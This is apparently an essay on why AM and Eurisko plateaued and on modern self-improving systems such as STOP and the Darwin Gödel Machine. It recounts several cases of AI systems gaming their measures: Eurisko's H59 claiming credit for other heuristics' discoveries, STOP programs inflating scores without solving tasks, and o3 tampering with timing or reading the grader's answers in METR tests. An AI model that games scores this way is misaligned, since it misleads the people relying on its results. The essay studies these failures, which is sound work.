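Eurisko was supposed to write the missing heuristics itself. For example, it tried to generalise a rule called H12, which it chose because the rule had often succeeded. As mentioned earlier, it changed AND to OR in the rule's quick check for relevance, and the attempt failed.

Suppose the conditions were that a task concerns a function and that the function is slow. The original quick check requires both, while the edited one needs only one of them. The full check rejected all the extra cases, and the looser quick check ran no faster, so the new rule only wasted time.

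Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would each have prevented the mistake, as Lenat described in 1983:

- Never replace AND with OR in the conditions of a heuristic.
- Never generalise the quick check.
- Never change the main connective in a slot.

All three fit the failure, and a single case could not show which was right. Eurisko therefore followed each only some of the time and recorded the results. It eventually kept the ban on replacing AND with OR, and a variant of the ban on generalising the quick check.

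Lenat measured the value of such lessons in another experiment. One heuristic, H13, was for making specialised versions of anything that was only occasionally useful. H13 was itself only occasionally useful, so Eurisko applied the heuristic to H13. Lenat then reran the program with four rules that Eurisko had written and rated highly during the first run.

| Versions of H13 produced | First run | With four learned rules |
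|---|---|---|
| Potentially more useful | 2 | 2 |
| Different in appearance only | 4 | 4 |
| Narrower, with the same effect | 180 | 9 |
| Too narrow ever to apply | 107 | 20 |
| Harmful | 5 | 4 |
| Computing time | 34 minutes | 9 minutes |

Eurisko made its own search for heuristics almost four times as fast, which is a small, measured case of recursive self-improvement. But the test favoured the learned rules, because Eurisko had formed them on the same task. The learned rules also didn't increase the number of useful versions, and Lenat found that only rules he added by hand could have stopped the four harmful ones.

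### Why better rules came slowly

Eurisko's most general methods had earned low worth ratings, but more specific heuristics were disappointing too. When Lenat and his colleagues arranged AM's heuristics from general to specific, they found that many of the specific ones were no more powerful than the general ones above them. In Lenat's example, a heuristic for hitting a noisy slide projector adds nothing to one for hitting any faulty device unless it also includes new knowledge, such as where the motor is.

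Each field therefore needed specific new rules, and testing a rule took about ten times the effort of testing a concept. Lenat's figures allow a rough estimate of how long a new rule would take to save the effort spent finding it. In the better of the two H13 runs, about one new rule in 20 was potentially useful, so finding one would take as much effort as testing about 200 concepts. Lenat's general heuristic for AM avoided 51 poor concepts in a stretch of 300. If the new rule worked as well, the program would have to go through about 1,200 more concepts to save the effort spent finding it, more than twice as many as AM defined in the whole experiment. By then the program might have moved into an area where the rule no longer helped.

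The claim that old heuristics decay is easy to confuse with the claim that a program cannot make new ones fast enough to replace them. AM's falling hit rate and the geometry trial support the claim about decay, although longer definitions may account for part of the fall in hit rate. AM never wrote heuristics, so its plateau doesn't show how fast a program can make them.

Eurisko found useful new heuristics for Traveller and chip design, but no powerful ones for set theory or number theory. Even the Traveller result does not show that Eurisko could have kept finding useful heuristics by itself, because Lenat regularly removed bad rules.

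### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Language models have made it practical to try this kind of self-improvement again, because they can edit code using what they have learned from human programmers. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) began with a short program called an improver. It took another program and a way of scoring it, prompted a language model for better versions, and returned the one with the highest score. The researchers then ran the improver on its own code.

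STOP starts with an improver, I₀, and uses each improver to rewrite itself into the next, so Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁), where û is the average score, over a set of tasks, of the programs an improver produces. STOP could change any part of the improver but not the language model it called, and it kept only one improver at a time.

The main task used strings of ten bits. Each string's label depended on whether a hidden subset of its bits contained an odd number of ones, and some labels were wrong. The program had to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4, the original improver scored about 61 per cent, and the average over five runs rose during one to three rounds of self-improvement, although individual runs sometimes got worse. With GPT-3.5, the average fell, and only three of 25 runs gained at least 3 per cent. This was partly because GPT-3.5 proposed crude edits, such as replacing random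 strings, which did little damage to a short solution but broke the improver. Eurisko's edits had failed on long pieces of code in much the same way.

An improver that GPT-4 had revised four times also beat the original on five new tasks. It scored 75 per cent on 3SAT, a standard logic problem, compared with the original's 21 per cent, but only 22.1 per cent, compared with 20.6, on a problem of assigning facilities to locations. GPT-4 had supplied general search strategies, such as keeping several good solutions and developing each, and these are useful in many fields.

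Zelikman and colleagues warned that the process could take a lot of computation. To test one improver, STOP ran it on five copies of the task, and each run called the model and scored several programs. Eurisko's rules had taken a lot of computation to test because of the same extra layer of work. Some of STOP's programs also raised their scores without solving the task. One returned its predictions in an unexpected format and received an "accuracy" of more than 1,000 per cent. When the researchers did not strictly enforce limits on the number of calls, programs that exceeded the limits scored better, and STOP selected them.

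### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A larger experiment, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The experiment replaced proof with testing. It starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, edit and run code. The agent can rewrite its own tools, prompts and workflow, but not the language model or the procedure that chooses which agents to develop.

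The system keeps an archive of agents. At each step it picks a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring, though any agent can be picked. The parent studies logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code to produce an offspring. The offspring enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

In 80 steps, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks that the system used for selection. On the full benchmark it rose less, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, so part of the apparent gain came from choosing agents that happened to do well on those 50 tasks.

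Zhang and colleagues also tested the best agent from the SWE-bench run with other models and on Polyglot.

| Test | Starting agent | Best agent from SWE-bench run |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, original model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |

On Polyglot, this agent did almost as well as the one that had evolved there, so its improvements did not depend on quirks of SWE-bench. They included editing files more precisely, and making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best. In the other direction, the best agent from the Polyglot run raised the SWE-bench score only from 20 to 24.5 per cent. Polyglot tasks mostly involve writing one file from scratch, which may give an agent less reason to develop good editing tools.

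The most relevant result for Lenat's theory comes from a version of the system in which the original agent made all the modifications. Its offspring improved early on, but the gains soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving. Both versions could write the same kinds of code, so the fixed version cannot have run out of possible improvements. An improver that never changes does seem to lose its power, as Lenat predicted, but the full system produced better improvers fast enough to keep going for 80 steps.

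In the line of agents leading to the best one, the agents at steps 4 and 56 scored below their parents. The line would have ended there if the system had kept only improvements. A third version, which always modified the latest working agent, did worse because one bad change made later improvements harder.

Testing took up much of the effort. The system tested each agent on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it passed, and tested only the strongest agents on 200. A score near 50 per cent on 60 tasks has a standard error of about six points, so the system could easily miss a small improvement, and a lucky score could look like an improvement. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues left open whether a longer run would have continued to improve.

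### Later systems and the fixed model

The Darwin Gödel Machine selects agents mainly for how well they solve coding problems, assuming that good coders are also good at modifying themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that selects by the productivity of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. It can favour a mediocre agent whose descendants do well over a good one whose changes to itself bring no improvement. This criterion is closer to what recursive self-improvement requires, but the evidence takes longer to collect because the descendants have to be created first. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which revises its own tools while working on a software problem.

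According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also rewrite the procedure that produces their modifications, and they have improved performance in more than one field.

In both STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the language model holds most of the system's compiled hindsight about programming. The agents find better ways to use that hindsight, but their experience never changes the model. STOP's results depended heavily on the model and were opposite with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Both systems also worked on programming, where the model already had a great deal of hindsight, whereas AM had none about numbers.

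Zhang and colleagues expected the fixed model to limit their system, and they suggested that future agents could rewrite the scripts that train it. They did not try this because training a model takes a lot of computing power. Each test would also require far more computation, since the system would have to train a model to find out whether a new training method was better.

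## Could the programs judge their own results?

STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine improved their programs against scores that researchers had supplied. AM had no such score. Lenat gave it concepts and heuristics but no problem to solve, so AM itself had to judge which concepts and conjectures deserved more time. If it judged badly, it would fill up with poor concepts, however good it was at proposing new ones.

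An evaluator can fail because it has no reliable test of truth, because it has no good measure of value, or because the program can raise its score without producing anything good. These failures need different remedies. For instance, a proof checker can show that a theorem is true, but not that it was worth proving.

### How AM and Eurisko rated their ideas

AM rated its tasks from 0 to 1,000. Each task came with reasons, and the heuristic that proposed the task rated each reason using a small formula Lenat had written by hand. For example, the heuristic for loosening tests that few things pass rated its reason at three times the ratio of failures to successes. In Lenat's example, AM compared 244 random pairs of lists and found only two equal, so the rating was 3 × 242/2, or 363.

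Another formula combined the reasons into a priority for the task:

priority = √(R₁² + R₂² + …)/1000 × (0.2A + 0.3F + 0.5C)

The Rs are the ratings of the reasons, and A, F and C are the ratings of the kind of action, the slot and the concept. The first factor cannot exceed 1. Suppose AM has four reasons to check its examples of primes, rated 200, 300, 200 and 500. The first factor is then 0.648. If the action is rated 100, the slot 700 and the concept 800, the bracket comes to 630 and the priority to 408. AM would then spend up to about 41 seconds of computing time on the task.

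Lenat called this formula an ad hoc guess and left it alone because it worked. Each new reason raised a task's priority, but AM could only check whether two reasons had identical wording, so the same reason in different words counted twice.

AM often based a new concept's worth on that of its parent concepts. Squaring, for example, started at 600 because multiplication was worth 600 at the time. AM also had hand-written criteria for judging whether a concept was interesting, such as whether an operation's results belong to the same set as its inputs. Lenat considered adding criteria for dullness, but a concept with several dull features often seemed unusual, and therefore interesting.

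Lenat tested how much the worth numbers mattered by giving every concept the same worth at the start. AM did noticeably worse but did not collapse, which suggests that the reasons attached to tasks did much to determine what it worked on.

Eurisko had a better source of ratings in Traveller, because a fleet either won or lost its simulated battle. But the result did not show why the fleet had won or lost. Energy guns lost their high rating because ships could carry enough armour to stop them. Eurisko instead concluded from these defeats that a weapon unable to hit at one range is probably not worth having in large numbers. Lenat thought this was a good rule that Eurisko had reached by mistake. Mathematics had no battles to win, so Eurisko had to rely on its own signs that a result was interesting and on people inspecting its work.

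### Truth by examples

AM could not prove anything. Lenat planned to give it concepts for proof but never implemented them, so AM tested conjectures on the examples it had already found. When it checked the concept of odd primes, it took about 30 known primes, set aside 2 and 3 as boundary cases, and found that all the others were odd. It then tested 2 and 3 and concluded that all primes except 2 are odd.

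AM reached unique factorisation, the theorem that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, by the same method. It had an operation that listed all the ways to factor a number into primes, and in every example the list had just one entry.

Both conjectures are true, but the method would also have accepted false ones. In 1919 the mathematician George Pólya suggested that, up to any limit above 1, at least half of the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. His conjecture first fails at 906,150,257. A mistake of this kind could also damage AM's existing concepts. When AM ran out of memory, it could permanently merge two concepts if it had classified each as a generalisation of the other, even if it had recorded a couple of exceptions.

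More examples do not help if they all come from a theory that people have built into the test. Lenat made this point about the Newtonian simulator, in which a program might find Newton's laws but not Einstein's. Mercury's real orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and Einstein's theory accounts for the difference. The simulated orbit would lack this extra turn, so Einstein's theory would fail the test. Similarly, Eurisko tested its Traveller fleets against the game's rules, so exploiting a loophole counted as good design.

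This problem largely doesn't arise in mathematics, because a theorem only has to follow from the axioms. A program that can check proofs can therefore verify results that nobody knew before.

### The rule that took the credit

Lenat discovered another weakness in Eurisko's ratings through H59, the heuristic that took credit for other heuristics' discoveries. H59 was one of the first heuristics Eurisko created, and its worth quickly rose to 999, almost the maximum. Lenat's team examined it with excitement but could not see what made it so good. They learned only through close monitoring that it was adding its name to every new conjecture with a high worth.

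The general problem was hard to fix because Eurisko's heuristics could edit all of its code, including any safeguard Lenat added. To prevent this, he finally set aside a small core of code that they could not edit.

A second bug arose during what Lenat called a "daring but ill-advised experiment". Eurisko produced a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. This heuristic was itself machine-made, so it was one of the first that Eurisko eliminated, and this removed the bug.

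H59 raised its rating by tampering with the records the rating depended on. A protected core can prevent such tampering, but a program can still exploit a flawed measure without touching protected code. For example, if AM rewards operations whose results stay in the same set as their inputs, a heuristic can earn a high rating by producing endless operations of that kind.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, described a modern version of H59 in June 2025. It had asked OpenAI's o3 model to do research engineering tasks, such as making code run faster. In some runs, o3 interfered with the timing or retrieved the answer that the grading program had already calculated. These runs scored highly without improving the code. People discovered this by reading what the model had done, much as Lenat's team had with H59.

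### How Graffiti and HR chose conjectures

Researchers later tried to define more exactly what made a program's result worth keeping. In the mid-1980s, Siemion Fajtlowicz began Graffiti at the University of Houston, a program that made conjectures about graphs (networks of points and lines). It used a stored collection of graphs and of numbers that describe them, and a typical conjecture was an inequality between two of these numbers.

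Graffiti's best-known filter, the Dalmatian heuristic, kept an inequality only if it held for every stored graph and gave a tighter bound than all the existing conjectures for at least one of those graphs. For example, if the existing conjectures implied that some property of a stored graph was at most 7, a new conjecture that lowered the limit to 5 would be kept, provided no stored graph contradicted it. The heuristic removed many true but redundant statements. Fajtlowicz then circulated the surviving conjectures among mathematicians, who tried to prove or refute them.

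HR, which Simon Colton and colleagues described in 2000, formed concepts as well as conjectures. *Discovery of Invariants through Automated Theory Formation* (Llano, Ireland and Pease, 2011) describes how it formed the concept of a prime number. HR stored each concept as a table of examples. It started with a table of whole numbers and their divisors, counted the divisors of each number, and kept the numbers with exactly two.

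HR next compared the new table with the others. If two tables matched, it conjectured that their concepts were equivalent. If one table contained another, it conjectured that the smaller table's concept implied the larger one's, and if a table was empty, that nothing fit the concept. Every number in its table of primes was also in its table of non-squares, so it conjectured that no prime is a square. Unlike AM, HR also tried to prove or disprove its mathematical conjectures.

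This method produces far more conjectures than are useful. Llano and her colleagues used HR to look for invariants, facts that stay true while software runs. In a model of a system for moving money between electronic purses, HR produced 4,545 conjectures in 1,000 steps. Some of their other experiments produced as many as 12,000 in a run, and only a very small share were interesting.

The researchers narrowed the search by using failed proofs about the software. They had HR start with the concepts in those proofs, then used the proofs to filter its output. A failed proof indicates what kind of fact is missing, so the program can judge a conjecture by whether it supplies that kind of fact. A program that explores mathematics without a set problem has no failed proof to use in this way.

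### Learning a measure of interest

HR rated its concepts using hand-written measures. Comprehensibility, for instance, favoured concepts that took few steps to build, and applicability favoured those with many examples. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* describes a system that was partly an attempt to improve on these measures by having a language model write the rating programs.

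The researchers made a list of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory number theory textbook, and another of 67 for a finite field, a number system with only 27 elements. An agent had 60 seconds to build a theory and scored one point for each listed item it found. In the evolved versions, a language model repeatedly rewrote the rating programs that had scored best. One version, EvoAbstract, also saved useful pieces of these programs in a library, which FunSearch did not have.

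| Source of the ratings | From zero and successor | From basic arithmetic | In the finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| HR's comprehensibility | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Several HR measures, equally weighted | 6.6 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o, average of 64 programs | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

Better ratings clearly helped. Starting from basic arithmetic, the evolved programs found more than twice as many items as HR's best measure. EvoAbstract's four runs in arithmetic varied too widely to show a clear difference from the library. A measure that GPT-4o wrote without any testing did little better than random actions, so its knowledge of mathematics was not enough to produce a good rating program at the first attempt.

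HR's novelty measure scored about the same as random actions. But the published formula gives a concept a higher score when more other concepts share its examples, which is the opposite of novelty. If the researchers ran it in that form, the result is not a fair test of HR's idea.

Even the best programs found only about 24 of the 180 items. They rated equality too highly, so the agent produced many redundant or empty statements. When the agent did reach the primes, its theory was already so large that it rarely used them.

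The scores also came from the same lists that had guided the evolution, and an item earned a point only if it was in the textbook. A valuable concept that nobody had thought of would have scored zero. Lenat's figures for AM's decline have the same weakness.

### What mathematicians single out

*What makes a theorem interesting?* measured which results mathematicians choose to highlight. It recorded whether contributors to Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, had marked a theorem as a main result, whether the theorem appeared on a curated list such as "100 theorems", and whether it had a name. It then tried to predict these choices from features of the statement and proof.

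The table gives the chance that each predictor ranks a highlighted theorem above an ordinary one from the same area of mathematics. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Predictor | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later use in other proofs | 58% | 63% | 63% |
| Statement and proof | 78% | 83% | 83% |
| Language model shown only the statement | 76% | 81% | 77% |
| Statement and proof, plus the language model | 81% | 87% | 84% |

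Highlighted theorems tended to have proofs that were long relative to their statements and that built on a deep chain of earlier results from several areas. Adding a theorem's later use to these features barely improved predictions of which theorems were highlighted. Taste also mattered less than one might expect, since a single set of weights kept 91 to 99 per cent of the predictive power of weights fitted to each kind of choice.

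The results for definitions were much worse. For the definitions that contributors marked as important, statement and proof features reached 61 per cent, the language model 55, and later use 68. On this evidence, Lenat's "convenient falsehood" that a brief investigation is enough comes close to the truth for theorems but not for definitions, which were AM's main product.

The success with theorems does not carry over easily to a program that generates its own. Every theorem in Mathlib is there because somebody thought it worth formalising. In a harder test, a language model wrote dull variants of 1,467 highlighted results, for example by making them more specialised or slightly weaker. Without clues from the surrounding text, the features picked out the original in 33 per cent of groups, against 21 per cent by chance. This small advantage mostly reflected the way the language model had written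 the variants. Programs like AM produce new candidates by making small changes to old ones, so they need to be good at telling interesting results from dull variants.

A program rewarded for such features could also cheat easily by lengthening its proofs and using unneeded results from other areas. The weights describe theorems that people wrote for other reasons, and the correlation might not hold once a program optimised for those features.

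### The verifier gap

The verifier gap, Cao and Yang's term for the difficulty of judging new concepts, can arise because a test is slow or because no test exists. A drug may need years of trials, but everyone knows what would count as success. With a new concept, the problems that would show its value may be impossible to state until the concept exists. Cao and Yang argue that entropy, for example, mattered because of the theories and technologies it later made possible, not because it improved a score that physicists already used.

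They suggest that AI systems should explore in large, varied populations that keep some apparently useless concepts until a use turns up. The Darwin Gödel Machine already keeps agents that score worse than their parents, though it still judges them all by a fixed benchmark.

Keeping every concept would make every later search larger. Cao and Yang's examples do not show how much to keep, because entropy, the gene and the algorithm all succeeded. To set a sensible limit, one would also need to know how many unpromising concepts stayed useless. The results for definitions in Mathlib support Cao and Yang's view that value appears through use, but even later use identified the important definitions only moderately well.

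### What a proof checker changed

AM's lack of a test for truth is no longer a serious obstacle in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI model, Claude. Computers had confirmed the hypothesis in more than ten trillion cases, far more than the few dozen after which AM would have accepted it, but mathematicians still regarded it as unproved.

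The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read before judging it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code successfully and several independent programs had checked the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported a separate check of all 175,187 files. The proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second checker found no errors in the 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results the proof used.

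A proof checker is very hard to cheat. The program that writes a proof does not need access to the checker, and anyone can repeat the check with different software. An AI system can therefore try an enormous number of arguments, including strange ones, and discard those that fail without asking a mathematician to read them.

People still had to check that the proof was about the right statement, because Lean can certify a proof of something slightly different from what its author meant. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and the community used two tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

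The problem also came from outside the checker. Bernhard Riemann posed it, and generations of mathematicians had shown why it mattered by proving results that depended on it. A program that picks its own conjectures has no such history to draw on, and Lean accepts any theorem with a valid proof, however trivial.

Lean also accepts any valid proof, however it reaches its conclusion. A version of about 76,000 lines followed on 25 November and passed the same kind of check as the original, which was more than 200 times as long. Neither check measures which version explains more or which intermediate concepts are worth keeping.

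Mathematicians were still working that out after the proof was certified. Rubinstein used several AI models to help write a guide to the argument in the style of ordinary number theory. The second draft ran to 265 pages and reduced the hypothesis to thirteen statements, but it didn't prove any of them outright, so readers still had to rely on the Lean version for the proofs. Some of the new constructions in the proof may be useful elsewhere in mathematics. If they are like the definitions in Mathlib, mathematicians will be able to tell little from their form about which ones are useful, and will find out by trying to use them.

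## How much of the discovery was the programmers' work?

Anyone with the right software can check Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, regardless of whether he or Claude did more of the work. By contrast, readers had to rely mostly on Lenat's own descriptions of what AM and Eurisko did. If he did more of the work than those descriptions suggest, a simple explanation for the plateau is that the programs stopped making discoveries when he stopped helping.

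People could help a system before a run by choosing its starting concepts and rules, much as BACON's developers chose its variables. They could also help during the run, or afterwards by picking out the good results and interpreting them.

### The thesis and the code

In *AM: a case study in AI methodology*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM to illustrate a wider complaint, that AI researchers built impressive programs without stating clearly what ideas the programs contained. Lenat drafted a reply in October 1982, almost two years before their article appeared in print. He agreed with their moral and wished they had picked somebody else's program. He also accepted nearly all of their detailed points, including these:

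- The thesis presents 243 separate heuristics. In the code, Lenat had often written several of them as one large block, for example three rules that worked together to find examples of a concept. Counted that way, AM had about 150 rules, some of them very big.
- Ritchie and Hanna could not tell how AM handled the heuristics that suggest new tasks. Lenat explained that he had moved them around from month to month and ended up with one long list, separate from the concepts. AM ran the whole list whenever the priority of its best task fell below a threshold.
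- Some heuristics had conditions such as "no other rule has found any", which make little sense if AM runs each relevant rule once. In fact AM ran the rules for a task in order, then ran them all again, and kept a trace so that each rule could check what the others had done.

Lenat's defence was that AM's control code worked as he had described and that he had only explained the rules too briefly. This is a significant concession, because his thesis credited AM's success to its rules. He also wrote that the passages Ritchie and Hanna found obscure were central to how AM worked. AM had begun as a project on programs that write programs, and much of its power came from writing and testing tiny pieces of Lisp. He had called some of this code a "hack", but he insisted that it contained knowledge about Lisp and nothing that steered AM towards particular mathematics.

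This means that a reader of the thesis could not work out which part of the program had produced AM's discoveries, but it does not show that Lenat made them himself. In the thesis chapter *Evaluating AM* (1978), Lenat proposed recording every use of each heuristic and its eventual results, but he could not easily do so because the heuristics were interwoven in the code.

Other readers had similar trouble. Daniel Bobrow, an editor of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, rejected what seems to have been an early version of *The Nature of Heuristics*. In *Your Paper on Heuristics* (1981), he told Lenat that the paper read like a funding proposal. He asked whether Lenat could plot any of his curves of a heuristic's usefulness from real data, or whether they were a metaphor. He also asked how much of the paper's main example had been done by a running program and how much was a proposed scenario.

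### AM without guidance

A user could steer AM while it ran. One of its heuristics, which a commenter quotes in the forum thread *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, raised the priority of tasks about anything the user had recently mentioned. But Lenat wrote in his thesis that all the discoveries and running times he reported came from "totally unguided runs".

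Lenat estimated that the best possible guidance would make AM two or three times as fast, and only because the user would already know where it should go. Guidance also did not always lead AM to new areas. When a user told it that sets were more interesting than numbers, it kept finding elementary facts about finite sets and never reached infinite ones.

If the runs were unguided, the loss of guidance cannot explain why AM slowed down during them. But the thesis covers only about 200 new concepts. The hit rate collapsed over the next 300, and Lenat published those figures six years later, so his statement in the thesis does not strictly extend to them.

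Help that a programmer gave before a run is harder to rule out. Lenat recognised that he might have unconsciously written heuristics that led AM to ideas he already knew. He therefore counted an idea as new only if neither he nor the user had known it. Two of AM's ideas met this standard.

One discovery was a class of numbers that each have more divisors than any smaller number. Twelve belongs to it because it has six divisors and no smaller number has more than four. The other was a use for Goldbach's conjecture in geometry. If you have angles of 0, 1 and every prime number of degrees up to 180, you can add two of them to get within one degree of any angle up to 180.

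In a passage he cut from the chapter, Lenat recalled he had not wanted AM to pursue either idea. He thought numbers with many divisors were much less valuable than primes, and he considered Goldbach's conjecture useless. This is his own recollection, but it is reasonable evidence that he had not fitted the rules to these two results.

The evidence is mixed on how much Lenat contributed to AM's more famous discoveries. AM found multiplication in four ways and had more than one route to the primes. On one route, it found that numbers can be written as sums of smaller numbers, tested whether the same was true of products, and collected the exceptions, which are the primes. Having several independent routes makes it less likely that Lenat had built in a single path. But when he removed equality from AM's starting concepts, it no longer discovered numbers, on which all its work in arithmetic depended.

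### What Lenat added to the results

AM defined a class of numbers with many divisors and found a regularity in their prime factors. Lenat then worked out a small theory of them by hand, and later learned that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined the same numbers in 1915. Lenat wrote that AM had produced "a couple of great concepts" but could not develop them well, and that a person had to finish its best examples.

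Lenat also interpreted AM's output, recognising arithmetic in its lists of identical symbols and naming the concept "Numbers". Both AM and Eurisko contained large blocks of code for naming new concepts, but Lenat reported that this code mostly merged old names, so the programs often asked a person for a better one. A good name helped people read the output but gave the program nothing new to work with, so it cannot have kept AM going.

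Lenat suggested that a person could finish AM's ideas by hand and feed the results back to AM, which could then look for further concepts. Together they might have stayed productive after AM alone had stopped making progress.

With Eurisko, Lenat did intervene during the runs. He reviewed the Traveller work after about every twelve hours of machine time, which comes to about a hundred reviews over 1,300 hours. Each review could change what the program tried next.

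Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40, and said neither could have won alone. By his account, the program produced all the innovative designs and design rules and recognised the importance of most of them. He recognised the importance of the rest and caught errors that Eurisko would have taken far too long to correct.

If Eurisko would eventually have corrected its own errors, part of Lenat's contribution was to save time. Eurisko's record for the energy gun is dated 4 June 1981, only a month before the tournament. With a later deadline, the program might have needed him less. It would still have overlooked some good designs, and nobody measured how much those mattered.

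The forum commenter thought that giving Eurisko even 40 per cent of the credit was too generous, since Lenat was promoting his software. In this view, Lenat won the tournament and used the program to run simulations that would have been tedious by hand. The percentages cannot settle the matter, because Lenat did not derive them from a count of anything. If the fleet needed both Lenat and Eurisko to win, there is also no obvious way to divide the credit.

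Lenat also improved Eurisko's work in mathematics. The program discovered most of its number theory concepts itself, but he tidied them up afterwards, for example by replacing a slow method of factoring numbers with an efficient one. Eurisko had a rule about inverses for finding fast methods like this one, but Lenat supplied the method himself.

### The missing experiments

The obvious way to measure a person's contribution is to remove it and rerun the program. Dietterich called AM "a methodological failure of AI" because nobody had done enough follow-up work to establish why it succeeded or why it stopped. He added that AM was not unusual in this.

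Some experiments on AM were easy for Lenat. He could give every concept the same worth with one line of Lisp, and adding the geometric concepts took a day. Others took a lot of computing time, because each test of AM without certain heuristics ran for an hour or two. He could not remove all the heuristics to get a baseline, since AM had no other way to propose anything and would have done nothing. Only somebody who knew the code could set up any of these experiments.

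According to White_Flame, Lenat's thesis named the Stanford computer directory that held AM and told anyone who wanted to "steal AM" to take all four files. Yet fifteen years later, Ritchie (1991) observed in *Learning from am* that very little research had built on the program and that its behaviour had been hard to replicate or extend.

Haase's rebuilding work is the best independent evidence from the period. His early prototype repeated about half of AM's reported results, so those results did not depend on Lenat being at the keyboard. They may still have depended on his choice of concepts and rules, which Haase followed closely.

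### What the recovered code can show

The code that White_Flame found in 2023 makes some of the missing experiments possible. A programmer called seveno4 has published a version of Eurisko that runs on Medley, with instructions for running it. The instructions don't mention any discoveries or any attempt to repeat the Traveller win. White_Flame has also published AM's code but doesn't report running it.

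The recovery of Eurisko has answered only part of Bobrow's question. Eurisko was a real program and still works, but it is still unknown how much it can find without Lenat.

Eurisko's records might help to divide the credit, because each concept had a slot for the name of the person or heuristic that created it. The slot for the energy gun holds the name of Lenat, who made it by editing the record for a nuclear missile. Johnson reported that all these slots held Lenat's name at the start of the Traveller work, and that more and more of them later held the names of heuristics.

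If the recovered files preserve enough of these records, someone could count them. But the count would miss rules Lenat deleted, and it might credit Eurisko with concepts he had tidied up. The records may also be misleading because one heuristic added its own name to other heuristics' discoveries.

A direct test would run Eurisko twice from Lenat's original fleet. In one run, a person would remove bad rules after every stretch of computing that would have taken the original machine twelve hours. The other would run unattended. If the unattended run reached an equally good fleet later, Lenat had mainly saved time. If it got stuck, the discoveries had depended on his judgement. Work that took 1,300 hours on the Xerox machine would take 13 hours on a computer a hundred times as fast.

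### Stalled or dropped?

AM is the only program in this group whose plateau was measured. Its hit rate fell after the first 200 concepts. Lenat wrote in the thesis that progress "ground to a halt" because AM never produced powerful new heuristics. In a footnote to another passage he cut, he wrote that AM usually collapsed near the end of its runs for several reasons, including a lack of memory. That could explain why a run ended, but it does not readily explain why AM's concepts had become worse.

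The evidence that Eurisko plateaued is much weaker. It was still producing results in several fields when Lenat described it, and he left to work on Cyc without showing that it had reached a limit. BACON's developers went on to write other programs, and Haase's Cyrano was unfinished when he described it. The claim that early discovery programs plateaued as a group therefore rests on one measured decline and several projects that people stopped working on.

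The programmers' help only partly explains why these programs plateaued. It made them look more capable than they were alone, and Eurisko stopped producing results when Lenat left because nobody else was running it. But it doesn't explain AM's decline, unless Lenat's preparation was enough for the first 200 concepts and no more. That would be hard to distinguish from heuristic decay, because the heuristics were a large part of his preparation.

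### A clearer way to give credit

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by stating who did what. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on a paper that does this, which Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted on 23 November. It gives a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, a set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The method makes no random choices and takes time proportional to the size of the network, which solved a problem that had been open for decades.

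Khanna and his colleagues wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the result.

This statement assigns particular tasks to the people and to the model, unlike Lenat's 60/40 split. A reader could test it by comparing the model's original output with the published paper. The word "minimal" leaves some doubt, which a full record of the prompts would remove.

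## Was the missing ingredient knowledge or computing power?

The AI model behind the spanning-tree result has broad knowledge and enormous computing power, both of which AM lacked. Researchers were already arguing in the 1980s about which of the two would have kept AM and Eurisko from plateauing. Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected computing time to be the limit, but in 1987 they blamed a lack of knowledge, and they expanded the argument in 1991.

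### Why everyday knowledge might matter

They thought AM and Eurisko had enough methods but started with too few facts, and they compared the programs to a campfire that dies because it is too small and too far from the nearest trees. People learn new things by connecting them with what they already know, so a program that knows little learns slowly and cannot easily tell which of its generalisations will be useful.

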